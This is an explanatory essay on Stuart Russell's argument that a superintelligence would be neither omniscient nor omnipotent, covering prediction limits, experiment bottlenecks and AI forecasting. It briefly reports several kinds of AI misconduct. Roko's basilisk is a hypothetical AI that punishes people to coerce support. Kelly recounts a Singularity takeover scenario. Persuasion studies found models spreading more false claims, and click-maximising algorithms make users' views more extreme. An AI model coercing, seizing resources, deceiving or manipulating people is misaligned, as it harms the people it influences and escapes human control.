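# Stuart Russell on why even a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent

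## What Russell wrote and whom he was correcting

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, credits him with educating generations of AI researchers through the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, and with pioneering inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. In his book for general readers, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), Russell argues that machines may one day far exceed humans at making decisions in the real world, and that the arrival of such machines might be the last event in human history unless researchers change the kind of machine they build.

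In the third chapter, on how AI might progress, Russell urges readers to imagine superintelligent machines more boldly than AI researchers usually do (pp. 93–96). He then sets limits on what they should imagine (pp. 96–98).

### Superintelligence, omniscience and omnipotence

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds human ability at achieving objectives across nearly all domains. Omniscience is perfect knowledge of the present and the future. Omnipotence is the power to bring about any outcome, regardless of the time, materials or cooperation required. Russell's definition of intelligence shows why people should not infer omniscience or omnipotence from superintelligence, although they easily do.

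On page 9 Russell calls machines intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". On page 14 he adds that whether an entity acts intelligently depends on what it has perceived. His example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims for longer when it senses glucose increasing and tumbles more when it senses a decrease. It doesn't know where the glucose is, but the little it can detect lets it do somewhat better than chance, which Russell counts as a small amount of intelligence.

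The word "expected" has a technical meaning, which Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces back to the philosopher Antoine Arnauld in the seventeenth century and the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth. Suppose a machine has evidence e and can take various actions a, each of which might lead to several outcomes s. A rational machine picks the action with the highest expected utility:

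EU(a | e) = Σ P(s | a, e) × U(s)

Here P is the probability of an outcome given the action and the evidence, U is how much the machine values that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. An omniscient agent would be a special case, one that knows which outcome will follow each action. An omnipotent agent would be another, one that has an action to produce any outcome. The rule requires neither omniscience nor omnipotence. A machine can make the best choice available and still lose, as a strong backgammon player sometimes does because of unlucky rolls.

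Intelligence in this sense also comes in degrees, whereas a single unknown fact rules out omniscience. On pages 76 and 77, Russell denies that superintelligence has any clear threshold. He expects superhuman systems for biomedical research, corporate planning and general knowledge well before anyone has a completely general one. Heninger and Johnson (2023) also distinguish superintelligence from omniscience. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, they grant their hypothetical machine arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory but keep it subject to physical law.

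Omnipotence is different from power in the ordinary sense. In his 2022 essay, Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others", which makes it a comparison between agents. A machine could have this kind of power over every human being and still be as unable as they are to travel faster than light. The danger Russell describes requires only that machines have power over people, so he can deny that they would be gods and still be just as alarmed.

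The alarm comes from a different part of the definition, which readers can miss. On page 11 of the book, Russell defines *beneficial* machines as those whose actions "can be expected to achieve our objectives". Dihal gives that sentence as his definition of intelligence. Intelligent machines achieve their own objectives, including any that humans put into them by mistake. Russell writes on the same page that if people give the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than they are, the machine will achieve it "and we lose".

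### Imagining too little

Russell begins by criticizing his own profession, writing on page 93 that the technical community has suffered from "a failure of imagination" about superintelligent AI. Researchers talk about fewer medical errors and safer cars. For the medical errors, his endnote cites the 2016 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, and for the cars, a newspaper account of an argument between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Researchers also tend to picture a separate brain inside each robot, while he thinks a single global system with many wirelessly connected bodies is more likely.

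He then asks the reader to suppose that nobody has invented search engines, which in reality took decades of mathematics, algorithm design, coding and experiment. A general-purpose system can, by assumption, do anything a human can do, so its owner could get the whole technology by asking for it. Russell puts the value of search engines at tens of trillions of dollars worldwide, extrapolating from a study in which the median American adult surveyed wanted at least $17,500 to give them up for a year.

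He then derives what he calls a lower bound on the abilities of such a machine. By assumption, the machine is more capable than any individual human. No individual can do things like putting an astronaut on the Moon, sequencing the human genome or running a country of hundreds of millions of people, but some number n of humans can do them together. If we make n copies of the machine's software and connect them with the same flows of information and control as the n humans, each copy can do one person's job better than that person did. The network can therefore do whatever the n humans can do, only better.

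Russell regards this as a pessimistic estimate because the design inherits the faults of human organisations. A group of n people keeps its knowledge in n separate brains, and the members share it slowly and inaccurately, which is why they spend so much time in meetings. A machine does not need to divide its knowledge this way. To show how knowledge can be overlooked when it is divided among people, he cites penicillin, which several people discovered, describing its curative powers in medical publications, before anyone seems to have taken notice.

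Russell's argument depends on conditions he doesn't state. Someone must own enough hardware to run n copies. Better members must make a better team, which is usually but not always true, since n brilliant negotiators might still fail to agree. The copies would also need equipment, just as the Moon landing took rockets and launch pads as well as people. Russell says he is speaking roughly, and the rough version seems good enough to get unimaginative colleagues thinking. In 2022 he included groups in his definition of general-purpose AI, which must quickly learn to perform well wherever "humans (or collections of humans)" can.

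The bound places the machine above a team of humans, but no team of humans, however large, has known everything. The bound therefore doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be omniscient, even with a larger n.

Russell also imagines single human abilities, such as reading, scaled up in a machine. A person might read and understand one book in a week. At that rate, all 150 million books ever written would take nearly three million years, but Russell expects a machine to read them in a few hours. An endnote to an earlier passage on machine reading gives the arithmetic. He allows about 10¹¹ computing operations per page, which he considers generous, and assumes that a Google chip of the time performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The chip could then read a million pages a second, or eighty million books of two hundred pages each in about five hours. The full 150 million would take one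 such chip a little over eight hours. A second chip would halve the time, since the books can be read in parallel.

The ability to act also scales, since a machine could control thousands or millions of bodies, while a human directly controls only one. On page 95 Russell imagines a machine directing thousands of dexterous robots to build houses, each designed to suit the people who will live in it. He also imagines laboratory robots running millions of experiments at once, and points out that machines can already reach people through billions of phone and computer screens. He expects machines to look further into the future than humans can, and more accurately.

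### Imagining too much

On page 96, Russell says it is a common mistake to credit superintelligent systems with "godlike powers of omniscience", by which he means complete and perfect knowledge of both the present and the future. A reader could get that impression from page 94, where he writes that the machine "can see everything at once" through satellites, robots and surveillance cameras.

He gives three limits:

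- A machine could not measure the exact state of the world, or simulate a world that contains the machine itself much faster than that world runs.
- It could not learn new facts about the world faster than real experiments allow, a point for which Russell credits the writer Kevin Kelly.
- It would start at a disadvantage in understanding people, because it has no human brain to use as a model of theirs.

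Set out in full, with the steps he leaves implicit, the argument is this:

1. A superintelligence achieves its objectives far better than humans do, in nearly all domains.
2. To be omniscient as well, it would need the exact present state of the world and a faster-than-real-time simulation of everything in it, itself included.
3. No physical machine can have these.
4. So a superintelligence would not be omniscient.
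5. To find out something new about nature, a machine must run an experiment or a sufficiently accurate simulation, and an accurate simulation depends on earlier experiments.
6. Experiments take time in the real world.
7. So a superintelligence would not make instantaneous discoveries in the empirical sciences.
8. Humans can understand other humans by using their own brains to simulate them, and a machine has to work from outward behaviour and the scientific literature.
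9. So a superintelligence would probably take longer to understand people than to acquire most of its other abilities.
10. An omnipotent machine could bring about any outcome, including its own omniscience.
11. So, since a superintelligence would not be omniscient, it would not be omnipotent either.

Steps 10 and 11 are a reconstruction, since Russell does not argue about omnipotence at all. The list is also worded more strongly than his own claims. He calls omniscience "quite implausible" and instantaneous discoveries "unlikely", and he says only that it is reasonable to suppose machines will take longer with people. His caution about omniscience is a little odd, since he calls the measurement it would require "unphysical" and the simulation "unrealizable", which would justify calling omniscience impossible.

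The limit on prediction is permanent, since no later improvement would give a machine complete knowledge of the future. The other two limits, on experiments and on understanding people, concern delay. Russell expects science to go much faster with machines than without them, and he grants that machines can in principle reach a superhuman understanding of people. Even if he were wrong about both limits, that would not be an argument for omniscience. Most of the passage's practical importance therefore depends on how long the delays are, which Russell does not estimate.

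### The basilisk in the endnote

In the text, Russell names nobody who makes this mistake. In endnote 52, he refers readers who want "the more esoteric risks from omniscient, clairvoyant AI systems" to David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which *Slate* published in July 2014. The experiment is known as Roko's basilisk, though Russell does not use the name.

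According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, a user called Roko proposed the thought experiment of that name in July 2010 on Less Wrong, a community blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reduce them. The threat would lead people who foresaw it to give more, which would help bring the machine into existence sooner. Merely hearing the argument would then put a person in danger, so it was named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Roko concluded that nobody should ever build a machine that reasons this way.

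The story does call for something close to clairvoyance, since the machine would have to know, perhaps long afterwards, who had thought about it and what they did next. The humans would also have to know a great deal about the machine, and Yudkowsky has said that nobody on Earth, himself included, knows enough for the blackmail to work on them. Commenters on Less Wrong made the simpler objection that once the machine exists, punishing people for the past uses up resources and gains it nothing.

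This is thin evidence that the mistake is *common*. Auerbach was writing about one thought experiment, and he wrote that at least some members of Less Wrong accepted its premises. According to the Alignment Forum entry, users generally rejected Roko's argument, and the sources claiming otherwise have offered no evidence beyond Yudkowsky's decision to delete the post and ban the topic for several years. People close to that community wrote the entry and have an interest in the matter, but the quoted comments support their account. Russell's own experience is better evidence of exaggeration. On page 77 he recalls telling a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, off the record, that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later the *Daily Telegraph* had an article online with pictures of rampaging Terminators. But the newspaper was exaggerating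 how malicious the machines would be, and did not discuss how much they would know.

Russell seems more likely to have been correcting an impression his own previous four pages could give. Readers who have just accepted a machine that reads every book and watches every camera most need the warning that it would still have limits, whether or not they have heard of Roko.

### Omnipotence and "quasi-magical" technology

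"Neither omniscient nor omnipotent" is a fair summary of Russell's view, but it is not a quotation. He writes about omniscience on page 96 but does not mention omnipotence there, and neither word has an entry in the book's index. On page 98, straight after the limits, Russell expects that with the help of superintelligent AI "we'll probably be able to invent all sorts of quasi-magical technologies", though he finds it hard to say what they might be. It would therefore be a misreading to quote him as saying that its powers would be modest. His reservation is about physics. When he recalls on page 2 telling a London audience in 2013 that superintelligent AI would help humanity achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, he adds the condition that these things are possible.

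## Why it could not predict everything, including people

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and is powerful enough to analyse all this information. He wrote that it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. The demon would need a perfect measurement of the present and enough computing power to work out what follows. Russell says on page 96 that a superintelligence would have neither.

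### Measuring the present

A system is chaotic when small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. An almost perfect measurement then gives an almost perfect forecast only for a while. If the error starts at ε and doubles every T days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the prediction horizon is

t = T × log₂(Δ / ε)

Suppose errors double every two days and the forecaster can tolerate a thousandfold growth in error. A thousand is about ten doublings, so the forecast horizon is about 20 days. If a superintelligence measured the starting state a million times more accurately, it would gain about twenty doublings, or 40 days, for a total of 60. A further millionfold improvement would add only another 40. To see a year ahead, it would have to beat the original instruments by a factor of about 10⁵². Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns in *Superintelligence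 is not omniscience*. They add that the improvements must eventually stop, because under quantum physics an atom's position and motion can't both be known exactly.

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula implies. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the larger systems. Each refinement of the measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first adds five days, the second two and a half, and so on, halving each time, all of them together can never add more than ten days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a limit of this kind in 1969, and later researchers have usually put it at about two weeks.

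Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged that figure in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather, and 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, traced the error back through the network to the starting state, adjusted that state slightly and ran the forecast again. The adjustments were on average about as large as ordinary errors in weather analysis, and they reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 of the cases, which had longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

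Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather of the following weeks to find the right starting state. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a second model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of GraphCast's gain must therefore have come from adjustments that compensated for its own faults, not from more accurate measurements.

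In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states alone and adjusted the model, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. A good fit in hindsight therefore cannot show whether the original error came from the measurements or the model. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that some of the corrections fixed real errors in the starting states. Two weeks is probably not a fixed limit for predicting large weather patterns, but even a 30-day limit would rule out predicting next year's weather.

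### Simulating a world that contains the machine

Russell's other reason would hold even without chaos. To forecast an event before it happens, the machine would have to simulate the world, including itself, faster than the world runs.

Suppose the machine performs R operations a second and simulates the world step by step at twice its real speed. Each second, it must reproduce two seconds of its own activity, which takes 2R operations, but it can perform only R. Faster hardware doesn't help, because a faster machine also has more of its own activity to reproduce. The simulated machine would also be running a simulation of another machine running a simulation, and so on without end. Memory has the same problem, because a full memory has no room for a complete copy of itself plus a description of everything else.

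The machine could avoid some of this work by taking shortcuts. For example, it might predict that a calculation will finish by morning without knowing the answer. But when it faces a hard decision, it may have no faster way to predict its choice than to work through the decision itself.

The physicist David Wolpert proved in *Physical limits of inference* (2008) that shortcuts cannot predict everything. His core argument concerns a machine that must say, yes or no, whether its answer to this very question will be "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong because it did not answer "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because "no" was its answer. Wolpert treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as a physical device whose answers are facts about the world, and he shows that for each such device there is some fact it cannot get right. The result does not depend on chaos or quantum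 physics, and it holds even for a device with unlimited computing power.

This argument is weaker as a practical limit than it sounds, since it guarantees only one unanswerable question, which may be as contrived as the example. Rivals are a more serious problem. If two machines play a game in which one wins by matching the other's move and the other wins by avoiding a match, they cannot both predict each other correctly. In a world with several superintelligences, each would find at least some things hard to predict.

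### Leaving out the detail

Russell qualifies this with an example. He can predict that on a certain Tuesday in April he will be standing on the stage of a particular lecture hall at Berkeley, but not his position to the millimetre or which carbon atoms his body will have taken in by then. Prediction, he writes, "depends on having the right abstractions", meaning descriptions that leave out detail.

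An abstraction works when errors in the detail don't change the answer. An enormous number of arrangements of atoms would count as Russell being on stage, so a forecaster can be wrong about nearly all the atoms and still be right about the lecture. Russell also makes up for delays, because he has a timetable and will hurry if his bus is late. He gives a similar explanation for why biologists can predict the properties of living things, whose feedback loops stop small variations from becoming large ones.

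Leaving out detail can improve a model's forecasts of a chaotic system. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained twelve neural networks of identical design on a standard toy model of weather, in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Some networks were given only the slow variables at long intervals, and others were given every variable at short intervals. The network with complete data reproduced the system's explosive growth of small errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network with the least detail.

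The same team found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps. This is weaker evidence than the toy system, because the one-hour version feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, giving its errors more chances to compound. In the toy system, the researchers could also add the fast variables without changing the step length.

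Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a coarse model learns the average effect of small eddies on large weather systems without tracking the eddies, so it avoids their fast-growing errors. About forty years of weather records turned out to be enough to forecast from past data alone, though one earlier estimate was 10³⁰ years. A calculation that seems to rule out a prediction may therefore assume more detail than the forecast needs.

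Small-scale detail can still matter. AI weather models do badly on extremes without precedent in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing small scales may be part of the reason. In their toy system, errors grew about eight times more slowly in the network without fast variables than in the system itself. Slow error growth in a model is therefore poor evidence of slow error growth in the real atmosphere, which weakens one inference from the 30-day hindcasts.

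### Ceilings and headroom

Heninger and Johnson wrote *Superintelligence is not omniscience* for the research group AI Impacts to question the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human performance. They point out that people can be close to the best possible performance at a task either because it is so easy that they already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. They put long-range prediction of chaotic systems in the hard category. Forecasters can often still predict the statistics of such a system, as climatologists do for an average July, but in some systems the statistics themselves change chaotically.

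A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that the title and the opening paragraph concern different claims. The commenter imagined an AI that could do whatever ten trillion unusually able and conscientious people could do, each thinking at a hundred times human speed. Like Russell's network of n copies, it would be far more capable than us without being omniscient. We can't infer from a limit on predicting the weather in October how well a machine could design an engine or win a lawsuit.

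Another reply was that intelligent agents often don't need to predict. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, and a roof protects people from storms they can't forecast. One commenter argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer, since a tiny push can have a large effect. Others answered that the machine would have to keep measuring and pushing the system, and that other agents could push back. Steering would therefore make the limit on prediction matter less, but mainly for a machine that can keep measuring and pushing and meets little resistance.

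Russell doubts that humans are "anywhere close" to predicting the future as well as physics allows. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, offers some evidence for this from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The questions were about events such as a North Korean missile launch or Greece leaving the European Union. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, and the others scored 0.37. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

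In the worked example above, tripling the horizon required measurements a million times better. The superforecasters achieved a similar gain by reasoning better, many of them working only a few hours a day and without special knowledge of the subject. Sotala concludes that a machine could gain a lot without considering exponentially more factors. He also cites research suggesting that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, probably because of limited working memory, which a machine need not share. But because superforecasters are human, their success shows only that most people predict much less well than is possible, not how much the best people could be improved upon.

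AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters. In the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, the bots followed in *AI forecasting in 2026* placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

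None of these results shows where the limit of prediction lies. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so forecasters can only be measured against each other. A tie between machines and experts could mean that both have reached the limit, or that the machines were still improving and happened to be at the human level when they were tested. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench's scoring, contains a hint of the first. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. The room for improvement may be small on questions that already have a betting market, but it could be much larger on questions that few people have thought about.

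### Understanding people

Russell's third limit concerns "one particular class of objects: humans". He writes that he needs no expertise in neural sensory systems to know how it feels when someone hits a thumb with a hammer, because he can hit his own thumb. Machines must start "almost from scratch" in understanding humans. He says "almost" because machines may share some human cognitive structure, particularly for perceiving and handling physical things and for understanding language (endnote 54). But he thinks their deliberation is likely to be quite different because their hardware is different.

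Humans' advantage in predicting other people may be smaller than the hammer example suggests. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, astronomers and chess masters perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors and court judges perform badly. Most of the professions that perform badly involve judging people. Shanteau attributes the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster soon learns whether it rained, and can practise the same task the next day. Having similar brains helps people sympathize with each other, but evidently does not make them good at predicting what others will do.

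Russell was also writing just before language models became the main route to general AI. These systems learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, who have written at length about pain, jealousy and what they did next. Strictly speaking, this text is still external behaviour, as he said it would be, but it includes billions of reports of inner life. The exception he made for language in an endnote therefore turned out to matter more than his general rule. The machines started with far more information about people's inner lives than he expected.

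*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents the most direct test, a model called Centaur. It is a language model from Meta, trained further on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen, and did so better than psychologists' specialized models in almost every experiment. It also worked on altered versions of the tasks. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that Centaur could recall strings of up to 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. So it can predict what people choose without working as they do, which supports Russell's point about deliberation but undercuts the conclusion he draws from it. Choices in a short experiment are also much easier to predict than the course of a marriage or a career.

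Persuasion experiments test whether machines can use what they know about people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or the model. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where one side did better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The most persuasive models packed their replies with factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

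The larger study deserves more weight, and it suggests that machines persuade mainly by producing arguments quickly, without a deep model of the listener. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson note that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they suggest that unpredictable people might be harder to manipulate. A LessWrong commenter replied that ordinary humans manipulate each other all the time. The experiments support the commenter, at least for shifting the average opinion of a crowd. But chaos in the brain might still offer some protection against precise, lasting control of one person.

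Russell's expectation that machines would be slow to understand people has therefore proved only partly right. Machines gained a working grasp of what people mean and how they tend to choose sooner than he expected. They have not yet demonstrated a superhuman understanding of individuals over months and years, and he may still prove right about that.

A machine might also make people easier to predict. On page 8, Russell argues that the algorithms that choose what users see on social media, which he does not consider particularly intelligent, have already learned to do this. They maximize clicks, and users with more extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithms can get more clicks by making users' views more extreme. Russell describes this mechanism but gives no measurement of its effect. If it works as he describes, a machine can get better at predicting people without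 understanding them any better.

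## Why it would still need experiments, time and materials

### Kelly against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough thinking alone solves real-world problems. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he used it to criticize people who expected a Singularity, a point at which self-improving machines make progress too fast for anyone to foresee. In one of their scenarios, a machine smarter than any human takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours. A few hours later it has worked out how artificial proteins fold and emails orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced devices. Kelly wrote that if a superhuman AI really did appear in February 2045, "not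 much" would happen the next day.

Russell argued that nobody has yet collected the data needed to stop ageing or cure cancer, and that thinking alone cannot produce it. Cells metabolize at their own speed, so experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly repeated the argument in 2017 as the last of five objections in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Russell cites this article on page 97 and calls the speed limit on experiments "one of the valid points" in it. He could hardly accept the whole article, since Kelly also argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Kelly told his readers in 2008 that they could relax, but Russell takes no comfort from the limit on experiments. Kelly did expect AI to speed up discovery significantly, so he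 and Russell disagree less about the pace of science than about whether to worry.

Part of the scenario Kelly mocked has since come true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins by computation alone, often in minutes. But it could replace new experiments only because it was trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining by experiment.

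### The cancer drug

Russell gives the example of a scientist, human or machine, who wants to know whether a drug cures a certain cancer in an experimental animal. The scientist can inject the animal and wait several weeks, or run a sufficiently accurate simulation. The simulation requires a great deal of biological knowledge, some of which nobody has yet. The scientist must first do other experiments to get it, and those also take time in the real world.

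Russell then explains why a machine would wait less than we do. It could run vast numbers of these model-building experiments in parallel, combine the results in one consistent model, and compare the model's predictions with all the experimental evidence in biology. Kelly is right that a complete simulation of a body would run slower than the body, but Russell expects abstract models to be accurate enough, so the machine would not need to simulate every molecule.

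Kelly's article contains an answer to this. A model runs faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and someone has to test whether the missing part matters. Those tests can go no faster than the living animal's body responds. But they need not all be repeated for each drug. Once a model has correctly predicted the effects of many drugs, a scientist can reasonably trust it on similar ones and inject fewer animals.

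Russell's doubt about instantaneous discoveries seems to conflict with his statement on page 95 that we may already have enough experimental evidence to devise a cure for cancer and "just haven't put it together". Kelly denies that any intelligence could work out how the human body functions from the existing literature. Both of Russell's statements can be true if devising a cure is different from knowing that it works. A machine might find the right treatment by reading, but it would have only a very good guess until someone tried the treatment on animals and people.

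Discoveries of this kind do sometimes go unnoticed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, gives an example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. A better reader might have saved much of that time, though it would still have had to test the idea in cells.

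### How much of the time is waiting

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which scientists spend two thinking and eight waiting for experiments. If a machine thinks ten times faster, the project takes 8.2 years. If it thinks infinitely fast, the project still takes eight, so the whole thing goes only 1.25 times faster. More generally,

project time = (thinking time / s) + n × d

where s is how many times faster the machine thinks, n is the number of rounds of experiments that must follow one another, and d is the length of a round. Eight years might be sixteen rounds of six months. Faster thought does nothing to them, but a machine that planned its experiments well enough to need only four rounds would finish in two years. Running experiments side by side also reduces n, provided that none of them depends on another's result. Kelly's argument is strong against a machine that only thinks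 faster, and much weaker against one that also makes n or d smaller.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how far better choices can reduce the number of tests. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r would lead to progress. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. The chance that its next test pays off is

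π = β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, and a superintelligence has a skill β of 0.9 at choosing which to test, while a human has 0.1. The machine then picks a productive hypothesis 90.1% of the time and the human 10.9%, so the machine makes discoveries about 8.3 times as fast. If productive hypotheses are even rarer, the advantage approaches nine, the ratio of the two skills, but never exceeds it. If each test takes a month, the human waits about nine months on average for a discovery and the machine about five weeks. Even a perfect chooser would wait a month, because it would still have to run one test.

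The ceiling of nine depends entirely on the human's score, which Luuk chose for illustration and did not measure in real scientists. If the true score were 0.001, the ceiling would be 900. Luuk also assumes that every test takes the same time whoever runs it, and that the agent runs one at a time. The model therefore covers only the effect of better guessing, but a superintelligence could also look for quicker tests.

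### Getting by with fewer experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that speeding up one part of a task doesn't speed up the rest. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, not 18. But they think a good enough reasoner can also shorten the other parts, such as the hour in the shop.

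Sometimes a test is unnecessary because existing observations already contain the answer. Several quick, unreliable tests run together may be as good as one slow, reliable one. A fast thinker can run many experiments at once and untangle the confusing data afterwards. It can also build better equipment. It might order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering each drug from a laboratory. It can also skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

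Yudkowsky and Soares point to space probes as evidence that people can already get by with fewer experiments. Software engineers experiment constantly because a failed program costs little. A failed probe costs a great deal, so engineers work hard to get it right before launch. They also give it general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth when they think of new experiments. The example does show that people need fewer trials when trials are expensive. But the engineers can also test most parts on the ground, and after centuries of observation they understand the laws that govern a probe's flight much better than anyone understands the workings of a cell.

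Their example of the Human Genome Project also gives them only modest support, since the project finished just two years ahead of a fifteen-year schedule, a saving of 13%. It helps their case more that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. If the researchers had had those methods from the start, the project might have taken a small fraction of the time, but developing the methods was much of the work.

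Yudkowsky and Soares's best example is Einstein. He completed his general theory of relativity in November 1915, and it was tested on new data about three and a half years later, during the solar eclipse of May 1919, not eight years later as they write. They are right that careful physicists had good reason to believe the theory before the eclipse. It was very simple, and it explained a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured and Newton's theory could not explain. Amodei describes the opposite situation in particle physics today, where ingenious people have many theories and too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

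Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce, as an economist might ask how much extra pilots help an air force short of planes. The limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these over time, for example by developing cell tests to replace animal tests. He guesses that millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person, could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

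Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. A thousand years in ten is the same hundredfold acceleration as a hundred in one, but the shorter period leaves less room for delays that cannot shrink. A line of research that needs four successive six-month rounds takes two years, so it fits into ten years, alongside thousands of others, but not into one. Amodei offers his figures for progress as guesses and does not count the rounds that any particular discovery would need. A machine far beyond the one he describes might also shorten delays that he considers irreducible.

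### Mathematics and medicine

If waiting for experiments slows machines down, they should advance fastest in subjects that need none, and mathematics is the clearest example. In 2008 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about a long random string of zeros and ones could not manage with exponentially fewer reads of the string than an ordinary computer. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run. The proof-checking program Lean verified it.

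The three days don't include the time Anthropic took to train the model or the time the startup took to build the system around it. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) also credits earlier mathematicians with ideas that the proof builds on. But the conjecture had been open for eighteen years, and the system could check its own attempts without waiting for anything slower than a computer, so d in the formula above was close to zero.

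The slow part of mathematics may now be human understanding. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the next day, reported that people had understood almost none of the proofs. People do catch up. When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* a month later, other experts had gone through the proof of that conjecture and understood it, though he had not yet done so.

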